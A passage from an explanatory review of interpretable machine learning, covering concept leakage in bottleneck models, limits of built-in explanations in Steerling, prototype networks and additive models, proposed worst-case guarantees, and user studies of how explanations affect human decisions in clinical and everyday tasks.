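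Concept contribution is the metric most likely to mislead, because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. For "years" in the example above, it is (4.5 + 2.5) / 8.0, or 87.5 percent, almost the same as Steerling's actual average. The named concepts supply only 4.5 of the 8.0, or 56 percent. If the named concepts supplied 0.5 and the unnamed ones 6.5, the metric would still be 87.5 percent, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the names. A separate figure for named concepts would be more informative.

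The concept loss is also hard to judge. Most of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage, so a model can score well by predicting that nearly all of them are absent. If each passage were labeled with ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.003, not far from Steerling's 0.002.

The team also tried removing the residual. This makes concept contribution 100 percent by definition, but the model lost enough capability that the team put the residual back. Some of what the model needs to predict text evidently does not fit into its concepts, even with three unnamed concepts for each named one. This experiment is the clearest sign that a more complete explanation reduces capability, though the size of the reduction may change in larger models.

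### What the split cannot explain

The concept layer shows that a high score for criminal sentencing favoured "years", but not why the score was high. The score is computed by the transformer below, which is as hard to interpret as any other. A score may also contain more information than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The split would correctly predict the effect of changing that score, but the reader would still misunderstand what the score represented.

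Exact prediction also applies only to edits within the concept layer. When Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept, it adds the concept's numbers at several earlier layers, and the later layers transform them in ways the split does not capture. After the first training run, steering often made the text less fluent, and steering towards some rarer concepts never worked. The team then trained the model to respond to steering. A language model rated the new outputs for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept, with a combined score of 1.15 out of 2. With the earlier version of the model, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had scored 1.16.

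To trace an output to training data, Steerling converts a passage it has written into a list of 1,024 numbers, then searches the training passages for those with the most similar lists. A separate, smaller model produced the lists for the training passages, so a learned translator maps Steerling's internal numbers into that model's format. The search finds text on similar subjects but cannot show that a passage caused the output. Showing that would require estimating what the model would have written without that passage in its training data. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and present the method as a computationally practical substitute. Someone investigating a false medical claim could use the search results as places to start looking for its origin.

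### Tensor-transformers and a division of labour

Tensor-transformers change a network's arithmetic to make its weights easier to analyse. Each neuron in a conventional MLP switches on or off depending on the input, so the weights alone do not show which neurons will be active. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs replaces these switches with multiplication. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them. If one sum is 2x₁ and the other is 3x₂, the result is 6x₁x₂, and the coefficient 6 describes how the two inputs interact, whatever their values. Riggs makes a similar change to attention. Almost the whole network then becomes one large polynomial, which researchers can study with linear algebra without running it on any data.

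Riggs trained four models of about 500 million weights on web text, with and without each change. Bilinear layers performed about as well as the modern layers they replaced. The model with both changes needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss and had about 10 percent more weights. Riggs assumed equal speed per step, although the standard attention ran faster because its software was optimised. Allowing for all this, Riggs estimates that the new attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better. Smaller tensor-transformers did much worse than conventional models, perhaps because the settings had been tuned for conventional ones.

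The experiment measures performance, and nobody has yet used the design to explain a capable language model. Writing out the polynomial would not help, because each bilinear layer doubles its degree, and ten layers give a degree of 1,024. Riggs expects that making the models readable will require further constraints that reduce their capability.

Riggs therefore proposes using opaque general models for low-stakes work, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For high-stakes work, such as driving a car, developers would train a smaller interpretable model for each task, or distil one from a general model by training it to imitate that model on the task. If customers paid for the added reliability, companies would have a reason to build such models instead of ever more general ones. Rudin makes a similar distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes work.

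The proposal makes interpretability more practical, because a small model may still be usable even if making it interpretable multiplies the resources it needs. It works best where a task is narrow enough to specify in advance. Summarising a patient's notes or answering questions about medication is high-stakes, but it also needs broad knowledge of language and the world, which a small specialised model may lack. Whether a task needs an interpretable model also depends on more than its stakes. An opaque model is acceptable for mathematical proofs because a separate program can verify each result, and the same could be true of some high-stakes tasks.

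### Distance from the leading models

OpenAI's sparse models write simple Python, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. Steerling can hold a conversation, but its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, a quarter of what GPT-3's training took in 2020. Its competitors are small open models released between 2023 and 2025, and it scores 16 points lower on average than the best of them.

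Steerling's developers also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Companies train the leading models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, and use them as agents for long tasks. Madsen and colleagues suggest that rewards could one day apply to the concepts a model uses as well as to its answers, but they have not yet tested whether the named concepts would keep their meaning under that kind of training.

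## Do built-in explanations stay true to the model on harder data?

A built-in explanation can mislead even when the model computes its output from the parts shown. In the simplified knee model, for example, each point of joint narrowing adds 0.6 to the predicted severity, which matches the computation exactly. But the score named "joint narrowing" might respond to the make of the X-ray machine, and a model that added up 10,000 such scores would be too large for anyone to read. Matching the computation, having accurate labels and being small enough to read are separate properties, and an explanation can have some without the others.

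On harder data, the labels are the weakest point, because the training data and the backbone determine what each score responds to.

### How concept scores leak the answer

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer beyond what their names say. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot separate them. A concept bottleneck can separate them anyway by giving cats a slightly higher score for fur and dogs a slightly higher score for tail. Suppose the second part of the network computes

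log-odds of cat = 100 × (fur − tail).

With invented scores, this gives:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Log-odds of cat | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.94 | +3 | 95% |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.97 | −3 | 5% |
| Either, with scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Dog, after a user sets fur to 1 | 1 | 0.97 | +3 | 95% |

The explanation for both photographs is "has fur, has a tail", which is true of both. The answer depends on a difference of 0.03 that few readers would notice. Even an accurate correction can make the prediction wrong. In the last row, the user correctly says that the dog has fur, but this changes the prediction to "cat".

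Joint training encourages this. Compared with scores of 0.99 for both concepts, the scores in the table raise the concept loss by about 0.07 per photograph but cut the loss on the answer from 0.69 to 0.05.

Leakage also occurs when the first part of the network never sees the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to predict from those two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true label for both concepts was "no" on every image, so predictions based on the labels would be right only 50 percent of the time, the same as random guessing. The second network was right 69 percent of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary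 between 4s and other digits, and that distance reveals something about the digit's shape.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another of the team's experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. When those two numbers have different signs, the answer depends entirely on the third, so a model given only the two true labels can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also contained information about the missing number, predicting its sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

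### Measuring leakage

One common measure compares each predicted concept ĉ with its true label c:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y).

Here I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces uncertainty about the answer y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. Researchers average the result over all concepts. Because the measure scores each concept separately, it misses information that only a combination of concepts carries. For example, if the fur and tail scores moved in the same direction for cats and in opposite directions for dogs, neither score alone would identify the animal, but the two together would.

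A low leakage value can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.0017 for an architecture called ECBM and 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. ECBM's leakage is near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

Other tests use accuracy to detect leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) predicts the answer from the concepts least related to it, once using the true concept labels and once using the model's concept scores, and treats any higher accuracy from the scores as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own architecture showed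 no sign of leakage, but LF-CBM, which doesn't use human concept labels, leaked strongly. This test shows whether an architecture can leak, but may not reflect how much a particular trained model does.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, passing on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. Havasi's team compared hard concepts with the usual soft scores on the 200 bird species. The concept column in this table counts only photographs for which all 112 attributes are correct.

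| Model | All attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, parts trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the network identified 82 percent of the birds but got every attribute right for one photograph in a thousand. The last model predicts attributes one at a time and can use its earlier predictions for each new one. It came within a point of the best soft model, but total training time was about five times as long. Correcting its predicted attributes also improved its answers, whereas corrections made the jointly trained soft models worse.

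The test favoured hard concepts. The labels give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that gets all 112 attributes right has nearly identified the species. The hard models also used a two-layer network to predict species from attributes, which is more flexible than the soft models' weighted sum but harder to interpret.

Hard concepts are far more expensive when the concept list is incomplete. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard and three soft models on three image collections:

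| Images | Hard | Soft | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

The hard models had almost no measurable leakage. On PartImageNet, however, 40 concepts have to distinguish 158 classes, and even a model given the true concept labels reaches only about 12 percent accuracy. The soft models reach over 70 percent, and 98 to 99 percent of their concept predictions are correct. Most of their accuracy must therefore come from information that the true concept labels do not contain. High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, because predictions of 0.97 and 0.94 both count as a correct "yes", even though the difference between them can carry information about the class.

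Penalties that push concept scores to be uncorrelated have worked less well. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one such method, concept whitening, and could still predict any of three concepts from the part of the network assigned to any other. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with s² is zero, yet s determines s². Penalising all dependence would be stricter, but many real concepts occur together, and a model that treats them as independent misrepresents how they are related.

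Developers can also add a side channel of unnamed features, like those in Marcinkevičs's ultrasound model. When Mahinpei's team added one to a model with soft scores, it did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked. Havasi's team combined a side channel with hard concepts, which leave no room for small differences in score. Their model matched the accuracy of soft models trained on the same incomplete concept lists, and corrections still worked. Users can also switch off the side channel to get a less accurate prediction based only on named concepts.

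### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues in favor of leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. In the main experiment, models for identifying birds had only 22 named concepts. A model restricted to these identified 47.6 percent of the birds, and one with 500 additional unnamed features identified 73.3 percent. Training penalized the second model for wrong answers after the software had set every named concept to its true value. This kept correcting concepts effective, and the named concepts were about as accurate as in the restricted model.

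The two models also seemed to use the named concepts in similar ways. On average, they shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.45 for two restricted models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01.

This is good evidence that corrections can still work despite leakage. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gain presumably comes from the unnamed features. Such a model may suit a radiologist who wants to correct a finding, but a lender who must give reasons for refusing a loan would have only some of them. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, and sets this problem aside because other neural networks share it, but in high-stakes uses it may be the main problem.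 *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues more narrowly that extra information about the answer can be useful if well controlled, but that a concept score should never carry information about other concepts.

### Do concept scores respond to what they name?

A model can also score a concept accurately without using the evidence the concept's name implies. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that saliency maps for "leg colour" in bird models did not highlight the leg, whether or not the developers had trained the two parts of the network together. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that a network could predict the length of a bird's bill without seeing the bill. If all birds of a species have the same labels, the network can predict those labels by recognising the species from any feature.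 *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found the same problem with chest X-rays. When every image in a class had the same concept labels, the saliency maps for all the concepts looked very similar.

Saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, and the choice of method changes the result. Alshami and colleagues measured what share of each map fell on the body part the concept names. For birds, one method gave 26 to 40 percent and another 53 to 68 percent. On Pascal-Part, every method gave less than 10 percent, though its parts are small and therefore harder to locate.

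The same team got firmer evidence by testing the models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is worse than chance, and detected the loss of the old one in 50 to 61 percent. They had apparently memorised which attributes belong together in each species. A doctor using such a model would run into this problem with a patient whose combination of findings is unusual.

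### Two findings against prototype networks

A prototype network's paired patches explain a decision only if they look alike to a person for the same reasons the network places them close together in its feature space. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

In their first experiment, they tried to make the networks match a prototype of a bird's head to another part of the bird, such as its stomach. They added noise that changed no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to see. The networks still classified the species correctly, so only the explanation was wrong. The attack counted as a success if it moved at least one of an image's five strongest matches.

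| Backbone and training | Accuracy on normal images | Images on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained on attacked images | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, trained on attacked images | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence lowers accuracy by about 20 points and still fails on roughly a third of images. The second experiment matters more in practice, since few people would attack a hospital's explanations. The team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2 percent on test images compressed in the same pattern and 44.8 percent on the uncompressed originals. The network had evidently used traces of compression to recognise species, but its explanations showed ordinary parts of birds, so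 nobody reading them would have found the shortcut.

Developers who know about this problem can largely remedy it with a simple change to training. When the team compressed half of all training images at random, accuracy on the originals was 76.3 percent, slightly above that of a network trained on clean photographs. Similarity scores also became much steadier, though not completely steady. But medical images differ in many ways that developers may not think to randomise.

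The other finding concerns the patch ProtoPNet highlights, which it produces by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and keeping the top 5 percent of values. This assumes that each cell describes only the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network a cell can depend on the entire photograph. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared these patches with maps made by tracing the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. They removed the pixels each map ranked highest, up to 2 percent of the image, and recorded how far the similarity changed. The traced maps identified influential pixels better on both birds and cars.

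A misplaced patch can make a sound model look biased or hide a real bias, such as reliance on a watermark. In one case, the patch suggested that the network was comparing tree branches, when it was also using the bird. Replacing the display method leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, so developers have little reason to keep the old one. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) also provides measures of the mismatch and a way to compensate for it in existing networks. The other problem is explaining why two patches count as similar. For this, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an importance score for properties such as hue, texture and contrast. A reader who noticed the shapes can then learn that the match depends on colour.

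### How curves and trees mislead

Additive models and trees on tables avoid most of these problems, but their explanations can still mislead, as some invented examples show.

When two inputs are correlated, the data may determine their joint effect but not how to divide it between them. If weight and waist size always rise together and jointly add 0.6 to the log-odds, a model that assigns the whole effect to weight predicts as well as one that assigns it all to waist size. Boosting in small steps splits the effect roughly evenly, but that split comes from the algorithm and is not evidence about the body. With a correlation of 0.9, the two models' predictions would differ for some patients, but in a linear model the uncertainty about each separate effect is still 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation.

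Pairs of inputs create a similar ambiguity. Suppose that smoking raises risk only in people over 60. These two models give identical predictions for everyone:

| Terms added for each person | Neither | Smoker only | Over 60 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: smoking + age + pair | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 |
| Model B: smoking + age + pair | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 |

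The smoking plot is flat in model A and rises in model B. Someone who reads the plot without the heat map for the pair would draw opposite conclusions about younger smokers from the two models. Software needs a fixed convention for dividing such effects, and readers need to know the convention.

A decision tree's explanation can include conditions that don't affect the prediction. Suppose a tree predicts an infection for patients who have a fever and are either over 60 or coughing. The smallest tree for this rule can test for fever, then age, then cough. For a 40-year-old with a fever and a cough, the path is "fever, not over 60, cough". But the prediction would be the same at 70, so the explanation includes an irrelevant age condition even though the tree is optimal and the path is accurate.

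Small changes in the data can also produce a completely different tree. If a tree that starts with age makes 180 errors and one that starts with blood pressure makes 181, correcting two records may make blood pressure the better first question and change every question below it. Both trees belong to the Rashomon set, the group of models with nearly equal accuracy, but they explain the risk differently. A developer can fit the model to many random samples of the records and report which inputs appear repeatedly. These counts are harder to interpret when two inputs overlap, because each may appear in only half of the trees even though every tree uses one or the other.

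Model size causes a different kind of error. A person can follow one path through a tree with 500 leaves, but not check the whole tree. With additive models, software often shows only the largest contributions, which can misrepresent the prediction even though the full sum is faithful. Suppose the top five add 1.2 to a borrower's log-odds of default and 25 hidden ones each subtract 0.06. The total is −0.3, so the model predicts that the borrower will probably repay, while every displayed reason points towards default.

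### Tests that can run at scale

Developers can automate several checks, each of which has a blind spot:

| Test | Procedure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove a named part and compare the change in output with what the explanation implies | Wrong names, and duplicate parts that make up for the one removed |
| Intervention | Edit the input or correct a concept, then check the response | Any change that nobody thought to try |
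| Planted shortcut | Put a false clue in the training data and see whether the explanation reveals it | Natural shortcuts that look different from the planted one |
| Agreement | Retrain several times and compare explanations | Errors that every version shares |

Ablation needs no retraining, but its results can be ambiguous. When Alshami's team removed concepts in order of importance, accuracy fell fastest in hard models and slowest in a soft design called CEM. A slow fall may mean that the model uses many relevant concepts, or that every concept contains the same leaked information.

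Hoffmann's compression experiment in effect planted a shortcut, and ProtoPNet's explanations failed to reveal it. The experiment also shows why agreement between models' explanations is not enough. Networks with three different backbones all lost over 30 points of accuracy on uncompressed images, so they had all learned the shortcut, and comparing their explanations would not have exposed it. Retraining large models for such comparisons also takes a lot of computing. Ten versions of an additive model may take an afternoon to train, but ten versions of Steerling-8B would take ten times the original computing budget.

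Automatic tests of how clear a model's concepts are also need checking. For concepts learned without labels, one method has a vision-language model describe the image regions that activate a concept, then scores how varied the descriptions are. It ranked two designs among the least clear, although people in earlier user studies had found their concepts clear. Alshami's team compared visual features instead of descriptions, and the results matched people's judgments more closely. But they introduced the new measure because the old one had disagreed with those judgments, so it needs testing on other models.

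### The agenda for worst-case guarantees

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so a model can pass them and still fail on an input nobody tried. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small features, each shifting a score up or down by 0.001. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1, but an unusual input that aligns them all would produce a total of 10. An average over ordinary inputs would show only the shift of about 0.1.

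A worst-case guarantee would limit the second. For additive models, the limit is a simple sum. If none of the 25 hidden curves in the loan example can contribute more than 0.06 in either direction, together they can shift the log-odds by at most 1.5. Effects in a deep network can't be added up this way, because its layers can amplify or combine small ones.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a physics framework for describing a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of the detail left out. For example, a physicist can describe a magnet by blocks of atoms and work out which properties of single atoms still matter at that scale. The equivalent for a neural network would group its features at a chosen level of detail and limit the influence of everything finer. Sparse autoencoders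 suggest that such levels exist, since a larger dictionary can split one "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

The guarantees are still only proposed. Greenspan and colleagues aim for tools that find natural scales in a network, rank features by relevance at each scale, and show when finer detail is safe to ignore. If they can't guarantee the last of these, they would accept "at least diagnostics". Physics has obvious scales, such as distance and energy, but nobody has established their equivalents in a language model, and the researchers expect the answer to combine several candidates. They also leave open which measurable signals correspond to behaviour that matters for safety. Until these points are settled, a developer who needs a firm limit on what an explanation omits has to use a model simple enough to calculate that limit directly.

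## Do interpretable models help the people who use them?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, so researchers have run experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help.

### Three benefits and how researchers measure them

Advocates of interpretable models expect them to help users make better decisions, catch the model's errors, and rely on the model only when doing so is justified.

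To measure the first benefit, researchers compare people's accuracy with and without the model's help. The comparison needs a third group that sees predictions but no explanations, because a good prediction can improve decisions by itself. To measure the second, they look only at cases the model got wrong. Reliance takes two numbers. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that a person agrees with, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. For yes-or-no decisions with a model whose accuracy is a,

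accuracy with help = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance).

Better decisions do not always mean that people catch more errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases:

| What users see | Right advice they follow | Wrong advice they follow | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| Prediction and explanation | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

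In this invented example, the explanation raises accuracy by six points because users follow the model more often, but they catch only two of its errors instead of eight. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from a model that was right 75 percent of the time. The experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

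When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

Someone who first says 150, sees the model's estimate of 170 and changes to 160 has a weight of 0.5. A high weight is desirable only if the model's estimate is better.

### The EEG reader study

The largest improvement comes from a prototype network for brain recordings. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and intensive care staff use it to detect seizures in unconscious patients. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half of them for training. The network sorts each 50-second sample into one of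 six categories: seizure, four seizure-like patterns, or "other". The correct answer is the majority vote of human raters. There were 124 raters, and two raters agreed only 52 percent of the time on average.

The network has 45 prototypes. Thirty represent a single category, and 15 represent the area between two categories, because many recordings show features of both. As in ProtoPNet, a category's score is a weighted sum of similarities. For one recording, the three prototypes on display added

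0.911 × 0.430 = 0.392, 0.900 × 0.371 = 0.334 and 0.760 × 0.548 = 0.417.

The least similar of the three contributed most because it had the largest weight. The full software shows these numbers and a map that places the sample among earlier cases. In the reader study, people saw a simpler screen, with one prototype next to the sample and a bar chart of the model's predictions.

Eight people finished the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. They classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. With help, their average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent, and they agreed with one another more often. They recognised 65 percent of the seizures with help and 45 percent without. Each decision took about 32 seconds with help and 25 without.

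*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists every reader's scores. Gains ranged from 11 to 39 points. The team tested only for improvement (a one-sided test), and the smallest gain would miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Practice may also have contributed. The five readers who worked without help first gained 27 points on average, and the three who had help first gained 20. If practice added the same amount to everyone's second attempt, the help itself was worth about 23.5 points, which is still a large effect.

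Eight readers are too few to show how clinicians would respond in general. The team also chose samples on which experts largely agreed and used equal numbers from each category, whereas recordings in intensive care are often ambiguous. The lack of a group that saw the bar chart without the prototype is a more basic problem, because readers who were right less than half the time could have improved a lot by copying the tallest bar. One reader commented that "the AI seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", which suggests the prototypes were not always useful.

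Kingery (2024), in *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, Duke University's account of the work, reports that the readers also outperformed people helped by a similar black-box model. That comparison comes from a previous study, so differences between the studies could explain some or all of the gap. Even in a direct comparison, readers using the interpretable network might do better while ignoring its explanations, because it was slightly more accurate than its black-box counterpart, with an average AUC of 0.91 against 0.89.

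### Experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of how a model is presented from the effect of its predictions. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for the ordinary ones, the same rounded predictions, so any differences in behaviour on the ordinary apartments came from how the team presented the model.

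The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, although following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

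The team then tested whether people would notice a large error. Because the researchers could read the model, they knew it would overvalue an apartment with too many bathrooms. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who saw the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who saw only the prediction. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any model did worse than people with none, and those who saw the weights made larger errors than those who did not.

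A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closely reproduced these results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. The weight of advice was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its errors.

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen. People who understood the clear model guessed its inflated price correctly, so they kept seeing that price. People with the black box often assumed it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. Another explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment.

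The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and warned half of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before, but the warning essentially eliminated this difference. This supports the explanation based on attention, since the harm occurred even without the guesses and a reminder to look at the apartment removed it.

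These participants were not professionals and had little to lose from a bad estimate. The experiments also tested only how useful the model's weights are to someone making a single decision, not to a developer or auditor. The researchers themselves found the model's weak point by looking at its weights, which shows how useful the weights can be to developers and auditors.

### Concept bottlenecks as decision aids

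The best comparison of a built-in explanation with predictions alone comes from two experiments with 705 members of the public. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to four groups. One had no help, one saw the predicted label, and one saw the label with six concepts that the model had or had not detected. The fourth saw the label and concepts, and could also change the concepts and watch the prediction update. Each person judged ten cases, and the model was wrong on two of them.

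In the first experiment, participants decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Accuracy was 76 percent without help, 81 percent with only the model's label, and 83 percent in both groups that saw the concepts. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the three groups with help. However, when the model was wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label.

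In the second experiment, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest. The values marked "about" in this table are calculated from the other two columns and could be off by roughly five points because of rounding.

| Help | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
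| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Most of the benefit came from people following correct predictions. On birds the model misclassified, people with help seem to have done worse than people without it, though these differences were not statistically significant. Because there were only two answers to choose from, 50 percent accuracy on these birds means that people accepted half of the model's mistakes. Concepts therefore seemed to help people catch errors in emails but not in birds, although one would expect the opposite if visible features were easier to check.

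Participants' edits give some support to the idea that people can check visible features. They changed 33 percent of the bird concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5 percent of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the bird analysis, accuracy in the editing group rose to 86 percent, a barely significant improvement over showing the label alone. This is weak evidence for the tool, because people who chose to edit may have been more careful. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had checked that every concept was visible in every bird photograph.

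### Built-in explanations among clinicians

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested an adapted ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics. The clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with prototypes and heat maps as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with predictions and to 14.3 days when the explanations were added, but the second improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

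Nicolson's team judged reliance by comparing the model's estimate with each person's first estimate. Suppose the true age is 170 days, a sonographer first estimates 150 and the model predicts 165. Moving towards 165 counts as appropriate reliance because the model is closer to the truth. By this measure, people responded appropriately on 65.8 percent of images with predictions and 69.2 percent with explanations, and the difference was again not significant. The measure ignores the size of the move, so a change of one day counts as much as a change of 15.

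Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six participants made smaller errors and four made larger ones, ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the team knew about participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. One participant complained that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its predictions.

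A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their average accuracy was 79.9 percent with only the system's predictions and 82.7 percent when the system also named and outlined the features typical of each diagnosis. That is a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images, so practice could account for some of the difference.

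This system is only partly interpretable by design. It predicts the diagnosis and the visible features through separate output layers, so the diagnosis does not depend on the listed features as it would in a concept bottleneck model. Dermatologists could check whether a feature was present in the image, but not whether the model had used it.

Some explanations help people predict what a model will do but may not help them make decisions. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototype explanations of a simulated racing car's controller on two groups of 25 people. The explanations helped users anticipate the controller's failures but did not increase their overall confidence. Knowing when to take over may matter more than confidence for someone supervising a machine.

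### Post-hoc explanations

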